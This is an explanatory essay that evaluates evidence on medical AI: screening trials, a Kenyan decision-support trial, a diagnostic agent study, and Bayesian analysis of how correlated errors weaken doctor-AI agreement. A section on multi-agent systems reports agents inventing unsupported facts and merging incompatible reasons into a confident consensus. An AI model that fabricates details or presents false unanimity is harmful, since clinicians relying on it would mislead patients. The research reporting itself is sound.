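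Some interval cancers are too small to see at the time of screening and others start afterwards, so not every interval cancer is the result of an error. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these from missed cancers by having two radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer. The radiologists classified each mammogram as a true negative, as showing minimal signs, or as a false negative. This method still relies on expert opinion, and the radiologists knew that every woman had turned out to have cancer.

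In a randomised trial, no one has to classify individual cases. Fast-growing new cancers should be about equally common in both groups, so if one group has clearly fewer interval cancers, the likely reason is better screening.

### The MASAI trial

The largest such trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), whose main result Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

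In the AI group, Transpara first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists could use the AI's output as they read. MASAI therefore tested radiologists working with an AI, and its results don't show how accurate the AI would be alone.

The table combines the figures from Gommers and colleagues with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

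| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%. A programme that needs far fewer readings might be worth adopting even if it found no more cancers.

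The MASAI trial tested whether screening with AI support was at most slightly worse than standard screening. The researchers set the limit in advance at a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support narrowly met this limit, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

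The 12% reduction in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the rates correspond to about 82 cases with AI and 93 without. Gommers and colleagues say the study was too small to show superiority, in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Some coverage still presented the reduction as established, including Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

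The evidence for higher sensitivity is statistically stronger, but sensitivity is harder to interpret. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of about 420 and 355. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so 65 extra cancers remain unexplained.

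Some of the 65 are probably cancers that standard screening would have caught at the next round, some may be over-detected, and some of the difference may be due to chance. All 65 count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. Without them, the AI group's sensitivity is 273 out of 355, or about 77%, and its advantage falls from nearly seven percentage points to about three.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more favourable. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which its expert panel regards as a sign of real benefit. Early treatment can help patients with such cancers, although some of these cancers may grow slowly and would never have caused trouble.

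The types of interval cancer also suggest a benefit. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than two centimetres or had spread locally (38 against 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. Later screening rounds could provide better evidence, because if the AI group's extra cancers were caught early, the next round should find fewer cancers in that group.

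MASAI has not yet shown whether AI support saves lives. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience. Even so, the trial is much better evidence than a high agreement rate, because it covers the women whom everyone cleared and does not depend on the radiologists being right.

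### Better diagnoses but similar outcomes in Kenya

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested for this directly at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The AI, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. It checked clinicians' notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice where it detected a problem.

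The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor, to use the clinics' software with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Two physicians, who didn't know which officers had used the AI, then independently judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. This still required expert judgement, but the physicians were judging what had happened to the patient.

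Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult reduces treatment failure.

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, perhaps because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, for instance, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. If treatment fails more often at such a clinic for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw comparison will make the AI look worse than it is.

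The finding that AI improved diagnosis comes from a different measurement, in which a panel of physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 consultations. The odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and ratings of treatment plans improved by a similar amount. These results depend on expert opinion about written notes. The software let officers copy the AI's suggestions into those notes, and a fuller note may make the same diagnosis look sounder.

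There are other reasons for caution about this measure. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found that documentation improved but factual error rates remained high, at roughly 26% to 36%. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues also found no clear difference in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in young children.

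AI may still have improved the diagnoses, but with too little effect on outcomes for the trial to detect. Treatment succeeded for 98% of patients without AI, so even a perfect system could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more. They estimate that detecting a modest change in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, could take more than 100,000 patients.

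The panel rated 918 of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers completely followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 and ignored it in 232.

A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The infant probably benefited, but one case can't show how often the AI helps or leads an officer to the wrong treatment, whereas the trial could count both.

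### How MIRA's correct answers were fixed

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared an AI called MIRA with physicians on stored records. MIRA questions a patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment within a simulated hospital record system. The cases came from real patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, and a second AI played each patient using the recorded medical history.

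MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases covering eight diseases. Four board-certified physicians working in the same simulation were correct on 78.1%, and a second group of six physicians, most still in training, on 71.1%.

"Correct" here means matching the main diagnosis that the hospital recorded at discharge. This is a better standard than a second opinion on the same information, because MIRA was given test results from the first 24 hours, while the hospital's doctors could also use later results, findings from any surgery and the patient's response to treatment. But the discharge diagnosis is still the doctors' conclusion, and its reliability probably varies by disease. A surgeon who removes an appendix can see whether it is inflamed, whereas pneumonia can be harder to confirm.

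Across all 574 cases, MIRA matched the recorded diagnosis in 98.6% of appendicitis cases but only 72.4% of pneumonia cases. The lower figure may reflect MIRA's mistakes, doubtful recorded diagnoses or both.

Ferber and colleagues included a hospital stay only if the discharge diagnosis matched the one made on admission from the emergency department. This was reasonable because an AI can't use first-day data to diagnose an illness that appears later. But the rule also excludes patients whom the emergency doctors misdiagnosed and their colleagues later diagnosed correctly. Those cases would show whether the AI avoids doctors' initial mistakes or repeats them.

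Suppose emergency doctors are right about 90 of 100 patients and the hospital corrects the other 10 diagnoses before discharge. If those 10 patients are excluded, an AI that is right about 79 of the remaining 90 scores 87.8%. If it is right about only four of the excluded 10, its accuracy across all 100 is 83%. Including them might lower the physicians' score too, so the exclusion doesn't necessarily favour MIRA over the physicians, but it makes both scores a poor guide to performance on ordinary emergency patients.

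Two physicians also reviewed 600 of the selected cases and removed 26 that lacked essential information. Another physician checked 90 of the remaining cases and agreed with the recorded diagnosis in every one. This check shows that the records support the labels, but it provides no new information about the patients.

Part of MIRA's lead may come from the simulation. Physicians normally order blood tests in ready-made panels, but in the simulation they had to select each one separately. They requested 28.3% of the blood tests the hospital had run, while MIRA requested 51.1%. Ferber and colleagues also can't rule out data leakage, since the records are available to approved researchers and might have been in the underlying model's training data. They suggest treating the results as a possible upper limit.

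### Clinicians, AI and the two together

Clinicians will work with the AI in most hospitals that use it, so it matters whether the two together are more accurate than either alone. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 healthcare studies of this question. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI working alone, and some did worse.

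These findings are compatible. If clinicians are right on 75% of cases, an AI on 85% and the two together on 82%, the clinicians gain seven points from the AI. The team is still three points less accurate than the AI alone, because the clinicians rejected some of its correct answers, kept some of their own wrong ones, or both. A study that compared only clinicians with and without AI would show the seven-point gain but not the three-point shortfall.

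The pooled figure is only as reliable as the reference standards in the individual studies. If a study scores everyone against expert labels, clinicians can appear to improve by copying an AI that imitates those experts. There is also little evidence about patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance instead of outcomes for patients or health systems.

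Liu and colleagues also compared ways for clinicians and AI to work together. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other. A hospital might reasonably choose the first arrangement for its accuracy, even though it makes the clinicians' agreement with the AI weaker evidence that the AI is right.

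## When a doctor and an AI independently reach the same diagnosis, how much more likely is it to be right?

When a doctor and an AI separately reach the same diagnosis, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability with new evidence, shows how much their agreement raises the chance that they are right. The calculation requires the accuracy of each, how common the disease is, and how often both make the same mistake, which studies often don't report. In the example below, two positive readings mean either an 89% or a 49% chance of disease, depending on the rate of shared mistakes.

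### From one positive reading to two

Suppose 1,000 patients visit a clinic and 100 of them have a particular disease. A doctor with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% flags 85 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Of the 175 patients flagged, 85 are ill, so a flagged patient has about a 49% chance of having the disease.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. Before the reading, the odds of disease are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A positive reading is 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5 times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds by 8.5. The new odds are 8.5 to 9, which is again a probability of 49%.

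Now an AI with the same sensitivity and specificity reads all 1,000 scans, and neither it nor the doctor sees the other's answers. If its errors are independent of the doctor's, then among the patients the doctor flagged, it also flags 85% of the 85 who are ill, or about 72, and 10% of the 90 who are healthy, or 9. Of these 81 patients, 72 (89%) are ill. The second reading multiplies the odds of illness by 8.5 again, to 8.5 × 8.5 / 9, or about 8 to 1.

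Independence doesn't mean that the doctor and the AI seldom agree. It means that among ill patients, and separately among healthy ones, the doctor's answer gives no clue to the AI's. Error correlation measures the departure from this, from 0 for independent errors to 1 when both err on exactly the same patients. If each reader flags a share f of the healthy patients and the correlation is r, the share whom both flag is

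f² + r × f × (1 − f)

For the healthy patients, f is 0.10, and with r = 0.5 the formula gives 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, so the doctor and the AI both flag 49.5 of the 900. For the ill patients, f is 0.85, and the formula gives 0.7225 + 0.0638 = 0.786, or 78.6 of the 100. A patient flagged by both therefore has a 78.6 / (78.6 + 49.5) = 61% chance of being ill. If r is 1, the AI flags the same 85 ill and 90 healthy patients as the doctor, and the chance is 49%, the same as with the doctor alone.

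| Error correlation | Ill patients both flag | Healthy patients both flag | Chance that a patient both flag is ill | Agreement on all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 | 9.0 | 89% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 73.5 | 17.1 | 81% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 76.1 | 33.3 | 70% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 78.6 | 49.5 | 61% | 91% |
| 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 49% | 100% |

The more often these two readers agree, the weaker each match is as evidence, because their accuracy is the same in every row and only shared errors can raise the agreement rate. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors nearly doubles the number of healthy patients whom both flag, from 9 to 17.

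When the doctor and the AI both clear a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is 0.3% if their errors are independent, 1.1% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.8% if their errors are identical, the same as for one reader alone. When only one of them flags the patient, the two readings nearly cancel out, and the chance of disease is about 14%, close to the 10% chance before either reading.

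These probabilities are lower when the disease is rarer. If only 1% of patients have it, the probability that a patient has the disease is 8% after one positive reading, 42% after two with independent errors, and 13% after two whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. In a screening programme, where few people have the disease, a positive diagnosis can therefore still be probably wrong even when a doctor and an AI agree on it.

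The table simplifies by using the same correlation for ill and healthy patients. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) set it separately for each group in a model of an AI and a radiologist. They proved that when a patient counts as positive only if both readers say so, the pair performs better with a lower correlation among healthy patients and a higher one among ill patients. In the clinic example, a correlation of 0.5 among healthy patients alone lowers the probability that a shared positive diagnosis is right to 59%, while the same correlation among ill patients alone raises it slightly, to 90%. A shared positive diagnosis is therefore weaker evidence when the doctor and the AI tend to raise the same false alarms, and a shared negative diagnosis is weaker when they tend to miss the same patients.

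### Condorcet's jury

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting agreement in 1785. According to his jury theorem, as stated in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), if each voter does better than chance and votes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty.

The theorem works by the same multiplication of odds. If both answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely and each voter is right 80% of the time, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each vote against divides them by 4. A doctor and an AI are a jury of two, so they form a majority only when they agree, and two votes to none give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Three votes to none give 64 to 1, or more than 98%.

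The theorem assumes that jurors err independently, which they can't fully do if they all examine the same evidence. If a shadow on a scan looks like a tumour to most competent readers, most of a thousand readers will almost certainly call it a tumour, even if the patient is healthy. Adding readers only brings the majority closer to what a competent reader would conclude from that scan.

### When varied evidence does not confirm more

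Philosophers of science have a similar principle, the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that findings from different sources confirm a hypothesis more than the same number of findings from one source. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis is not always true.

In a simple version of their model, an instrument gives either correct results or random ones, and the investigator doesn't know which. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true and each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable. An unreliable instrument gives a positive result 20% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Positive results from two separate instruments raise the probability of the hypothesis to 36%, while two from the same instrument raise it to 45%. Repeating the test on one instrument raises the probability more because an unreliable instrument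 would seldom give two positives in a row, so the second positive is also evidence that the instrument is reliable.

The exception applies only to poor instruments. In this version, repeating a test is better than using a second instrument only if a positive result is less than 50% likely even when the hypothesis is true. That likelihood is 36% in the example here, whereas a doctor or an AI with a sensitivity of 85% is well above the limit. If each instrument is instead 80% likely to be reliable, the hypothesis is 98% likely to be true after positive results from two separate instruments, and 92% likely after two positive results from the same instrument.

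The case for asking the same source twice also assumes that unreliable sources answer at random. François Claveau objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013) that they may instead be systematically biased. An AI that mistakes a scar for a tumour will probably do so again on the same scan. If an unreliable source always repeats its first answer, asking it twice adds nothing, and a separate source is again more useful.

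In practice, a more independent source may be the worse choice for a hospital if it is less accurate. Suppose a second AI's errors are fully independent of the doctor's, but its sensitivity and specificity are only 60%. Its agreement raises the probability that the doctor's diagnosis is right from 49% to 59%. Agreement from the more accurate AI in the table raises it to 61%, even when that AI's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the doctor's.

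### Why a doctor and an AI make the same mistakes

Doctors' mistakes can reach an AI through the text it learns from as well as through experts' labels. Language models learn from textbooks, articles and case reports that doctors wrote, and Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, note that the models may absorb the same rules of thumb that mislead clinicians. Poor data about a patient can also mislead both the doctor and the AI, even if their training had nothing in common. A blurred image may hide a fracture from both, and a medical history that omits a drug the patient takes will mislead anyone who relies on it.

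Some cases are also harder than others, so even readers with nothing else in common make some of the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Suppose that in the clinic example, 10% of both ill and healthy patients have a scar that resembles a tumour. The doctor and the AI each flag 82% of the healthy patients with a scar and 2% of those without one, so each still flags 10% of healthy patients overall. Within each of these two groups, their errors are independent. Even so, the number of healthy patients they both flag rises from 9 to about 61, an error correlation of 0.64. If they detect the disease independently, the chance that a patient they both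 flag is ill falls from 89% to 54%.

Almost all of the false matches in this example come from patients with scars. Two positive readings mean a chance of disease above 99% for a patient without a scar, but raise it only from 10% to about 11% for a patient with one. A published error correlation averages over such groups, so a doctor who knows that the patient has an old scar should give the AI's agreement much less weight than the average suggests.

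There are also reasons to expect doctors and language models to make different mistakes. Doctors get tired and overestimate the likelihood of diseases they have seen recently. Language models invent facts, and they change their answers when the same clinical information comes in a different order. Amoei and colleagues warn that even errors with the same name, such as anchoring on a first impression, may occur on different cases in doctors and in models, so researchers have to measure how much the errors overlap.

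A doctor and an AI can also lose their independence if either sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. In 58 cases examined afterwards, the AI gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. A second doctor may not be independent either if both doctors use the same AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement among radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they had the AI's help.

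### Measuring the overlap

To measure error correlation, researchers have to score the doctor and the AI on the same cases against a reference standard. Amoei and colleagues propose that every hospital do this before adopting a language model, and they give a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong on 8% of them, only the model on 6%, and both on 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, about half the 1.5% in the example.

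Those numbers give an error correlation of only about 0.1, because the correlation stays low when both readers are usually right. A hospital that dismisses a correlation this small as negligible might get twice as many shared errors as it expected.

Measuring the rate of shared errors takes many cases because such errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital reject a model if this rate is more than 1.2 times what it would be if the model's errors were independent of the doctors'. If the data can't rule out a rate that high, the hospital would have to check more cases or restrict the model's use. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis in 20,000 cases. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published a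 breakdown of shared errors for its own doctors and a language model, so the available measurements come from research studies, most of them on selected cases.

### Physicians and language models on 2,133 cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals post and solve cases. The data included 40,762 diagnoses from 3,669 physicians, 59% of whom were residents. A physician could name one disease or give a ranked list.

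The researchers gave the same text to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, and asked each to rank its five most probable diagnoses. Each case's author had supplied the correct diagnosis, and an expert panel had checked it. Physicians saw it only after answering.

| Who missed the diagnosis | How often | Who might have found it | How often they did |
|---|---|---|---|
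| A model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
| One physician | 49% | A model | 31–51% |
| A model | 34–54% | Five physicians together | 55–65% |
| Five physicians together | 22% | A model | 17–32% |

The ranges cover the five models, and the last column counts only cases the first party missed. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, a physician working alone named it about a third of the time. Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, but adding one physician's answer improved the results of all five.

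However, the errors were correlated. The best model missed 34% of cases and a physician missed 49%, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 17%. Based on the table, both were wrong on about 24%, which gives an error correlation of about 0.3. The correlation is nearly the same for the worst model. In the clinic example, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the probability that a matching diagnosis is right from 89% to 70%.

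That estimate is rough for several reasons. Models always gave five diagnoses and physicians often gave fewer, which makes physicians look more likely to miss the answer. The platform's editors may also have preferred instructive cases to very common ones. The researchers also used software to decide whether two phrases meant the same disease. According to the preprint *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024), direct word matching worked for 90% of the correct answers, and a language-processing model matched the rest by similarity of meaning. If that model matched a correct answer to the wrong disease, a case that the physician and the AI both diagnosed correctly could have been counted as a shared error.

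Zöller and colleagues also found that a physician and a model were less likely to put the same disease first when both were wrong than across all cases. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong.

Suppose two diagnosticians are each right on 60% of cases, and whether one is right doesn't affect the chance that the other is. Of 100 cases, both are right on 36 and both are wrong on 16. If they give the same wrong diagnosis in a tenth of those 16 cases, they agree on a wrong answer 1.6 times, and their shared diagnosis is right 96% of the time. If they give the same wrong diagnosis in 60% of the 16, they agree on a wrong answer 9.6 times, and their shared diagnosis is right only 79% of the time. A model's agreement with a physician is therefore better evidence than its agreement with an equally accurate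 model that tends to make the same mistakes.

### Newer models and the cases nobody solves

The five models in that study are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more accurate. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent systems on 150 invented primary-care consultations in Polish. The systems were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Kimi K3 and Doctorina, which is made by the company that employed most of the researchers. Eight physicians also took part, with one or two assigned to each case. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 82% of cases, while the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 57%.

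All five AIs were wrong on eight of the 150 cases. If their errors had been independent, this would probably not have happened even once. On seven of the eight, every physician who saw the case was wrong too. Physicians missed 43% of all cases, so if their errors had been unrelated to the AIs', they would have missed about three of the eight. Some of these cases may have been hard for everyone, and in others the reference diagnosis may have been doubtful, since the patients were invented and no later test could check it.

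*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* shows a similar pattern in 40 rare-disease cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 36. A majority of the senior physicians were right on 23 of those 36, and a majority of the less experienced physicians were right on 16. The model's four errors were all on cases that most physicians in each group also got wrong.

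Both studies are small, but they suggest that as an AI improves, its remaining errors may increasingly be ones that doctors also make. Suppose the AI in the clinic example improves to a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 99%, and the doctor also makes every error it still makes. The chance of disease is then 92% given a positive reading from the AI, and 90% if the doctor's reading is also positive. The patient is much better off than with the older AI, but the doctor's agreement no longer makes a positive diagnosis more likely to be right.

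The same condition limits how accurate a doctor and an AI can be together, since the doctor can improve on the AI only by being right where it is wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes four medical settings, involving MRI scans, heart tracings and two kinds of endoscopy, in which the AI was more accurate than unaided experts. Pairing them brought no gain over the AI alone, because the experts did not correct its errors.

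### Shared errors in medical images

In some kinds of imaging, doctors and AI seem to miss fewer of the same cases. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* tested a radiologist and an AI on X-rays of 197 hip fractures in which the bone had cracked but not shifted. The radiologist missed significantly more fractures than the AI, but only two were missed by both. If neither found a fracture on this kind of X-ray, that would be strong evidence that there wasn't one.

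*A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* is one of the few studies that directly report how often a doctor and an AI were right when they agreed. The radiologist and the AI each staged 46 cancers, and each was right on a little over 80%, judged by pathology. They agreed on 35 cancers and were right about 33 of them, or 94%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 98%. If two readers this accurate made independent errors on a yes-or-no question, their shared answers would be right about 95% of the time. On the 11 cancers where they disagreed, neither was clearly more accurate, with the radiologist right on five and the AI on four.

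*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines what AI and radiologists each tend to miss in mammograms. The researchers searched 1,829 examinations for cancers on which a commercial AI and radiologists had differed, and 26 remained after exclusions. The AI had missed 15 of these, and at least one radiologist had missed the other 11. Fourteen radiologists then described all 26 without knowing the patients' histories.

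The cancers that the AI missed were smaller, with a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 for those that radiologists missed. This suggests that they miss cancers for different reasons. The AI may have difficulty detecting faint signs, while radiologists sometimes overlook a lesion that other radiologists can see easily. Other differences, such as more calcium deposits in the cancers that radiologists missed, could be due to chance.

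Van Winkel and colleagues chose these cancers because the AI and a radiologist had disagreed, so the study can't show how many cancers both would miss. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where five radiologists and an AI all read the same 95 cancers. The AI missed eight, which were again smaller than average. Fifteen were missed by at least one radiologist. The researchers don't report how many cancers were in both groups, so the number could be anywhere from zero to eight.

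A 2024 mammography study by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Amoei and colleagues, found that lesions radiologists had difficulty diagnosing were also difficult for the AI. This is compatible with the difference in size, since two readers can find the same cases hardest and still each miss some that the other catches.

### How many opinions are several AIs worth?

A hospital could ask several AIs instead of one and trust a diagnosis when they all agree. Statisticians have a formula for how much independent information such a panel holds. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

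n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten judges count as ten votes if their errors are independent and as one if their errors are identical. As n grows, the number of votes approaches 1 / r, so at a correlation of 0.4 no number of judges can count as more than 2.5 votes. For a doctor and an AI with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1.33 votes. In the clinic example, their two positive readings shift the odds about as much as 1.24 independent readings would, so the formula is a reasonable approximation.

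Kohli tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference standard was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. Kohli gives a figure of 5.79 for human annotators on the same task.

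The majority answer of the nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. A majority of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The difficulty of the questions, measured by how much people disagreed about each one, explained only about 7% of the shortfall, and the models had mistakes in common that people did not share.

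Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the test to 32 models and still found only about two effective votes. They also showed that the number depends on the panel's purpose. The same panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people when they measured how well its votes reproduced the spread of human opinion.

More accurate AI models do not make more independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs.

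*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same with newer systems. Models chose the better of two answers to a question. Ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

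Adding the small models to a group of leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, because the two kinds of model made different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models. A doctor can likewise lose accuracy by consulting a weaker AI, even if its mistakes are more independent of the doctor's own.

None of these panels answered medical questions, so the exact correlations may not hold in medicine. But the results of Zöller and colleagues and of Nkansah and colleagues suggest that the pattern holds there.

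### False consensus among medical AI agents

Some developers have copies of a language model discuss a case before answering, in imitation of a hospital team meeting. The copies play roles such as cardiologist and radiologist, comment on one another's views and produce a joint diagnosis. The discussion might expose errors, but it also removes whatever independence the copies had at the start.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how six such systems reached their answers. They read logs of the discussions and identified ten recurring failures, then had another AI look for those failures in 14,400 runs on questions about medical texts and images.

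| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated their first views instead of rechecking the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent did not use the specialist knowledge its role called for | 42.7% |
| The system gave extra weight to an answer because of the agent's role | 28.8% |
| An agent contradicted its own earlier view | 18.5% |
| An agent introduced a fact or visual detail with no support in the case | 16.6% |
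| The system ignored contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority overrode a correct minority | 5.1% |

In one case, an agent looking at a photograph of a tissue specimen mistook the label for a surgical clamp and concluded that the picture came from an operation. It had chosen the right answer at first, but the other agents relied on its false description instead of looking at the image again. In other cases, several agents picked the same option for incompatible reasons, and the system merged those reasons into one confident explanation. Counting those agents as separate votes would be a mistake, because at least some of them must have reached the answer by faulty reasoning.

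The agents deferred to particular roles more often as they combined their views, rising from 35% at the first such step to 69% at the third. The cases that needed a third step may have been more contentious, which could explain part of the rise.

The rates are probably somewhat too high. Zhu and colleagues had medical experts check the auditing AI's judgments on 400 examples, half of which it had flagged. The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags, about a quarter, while the AI had missed only six real failures. The 98% figure may also be high partly because the definition of repetition is broad, since an agent whose first view is correct has good reason to repeat it.

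Discussion did not reliably improve the answers either. The systems beat a single model in some tests but did worse in many where the single model was already strong. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat even a unanimous recommendation from such a system as a hypothesis to check, and want developers to show the dissenting views along with the final answer. Without those views, a clinician can't tell whether the agents agreed from the start or the majority overruled the one that was right.

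## How often do doctors follow an AI that is wrong?

A doctor who sees an AI's wrong answer may adopt it, and the mistake then looks like agreement. In simulated consultations in Madrid, doctors' first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion 57% of the time when they could see it and 40% of the time when they couldn't (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*). So most of the doctors who matched a wrong suggestion would probably have made the same mistake without it. Some other experiments report much larger effects, but several don't measure how often doctors make the same errors unaided.

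### Planted errors and the missing comparison

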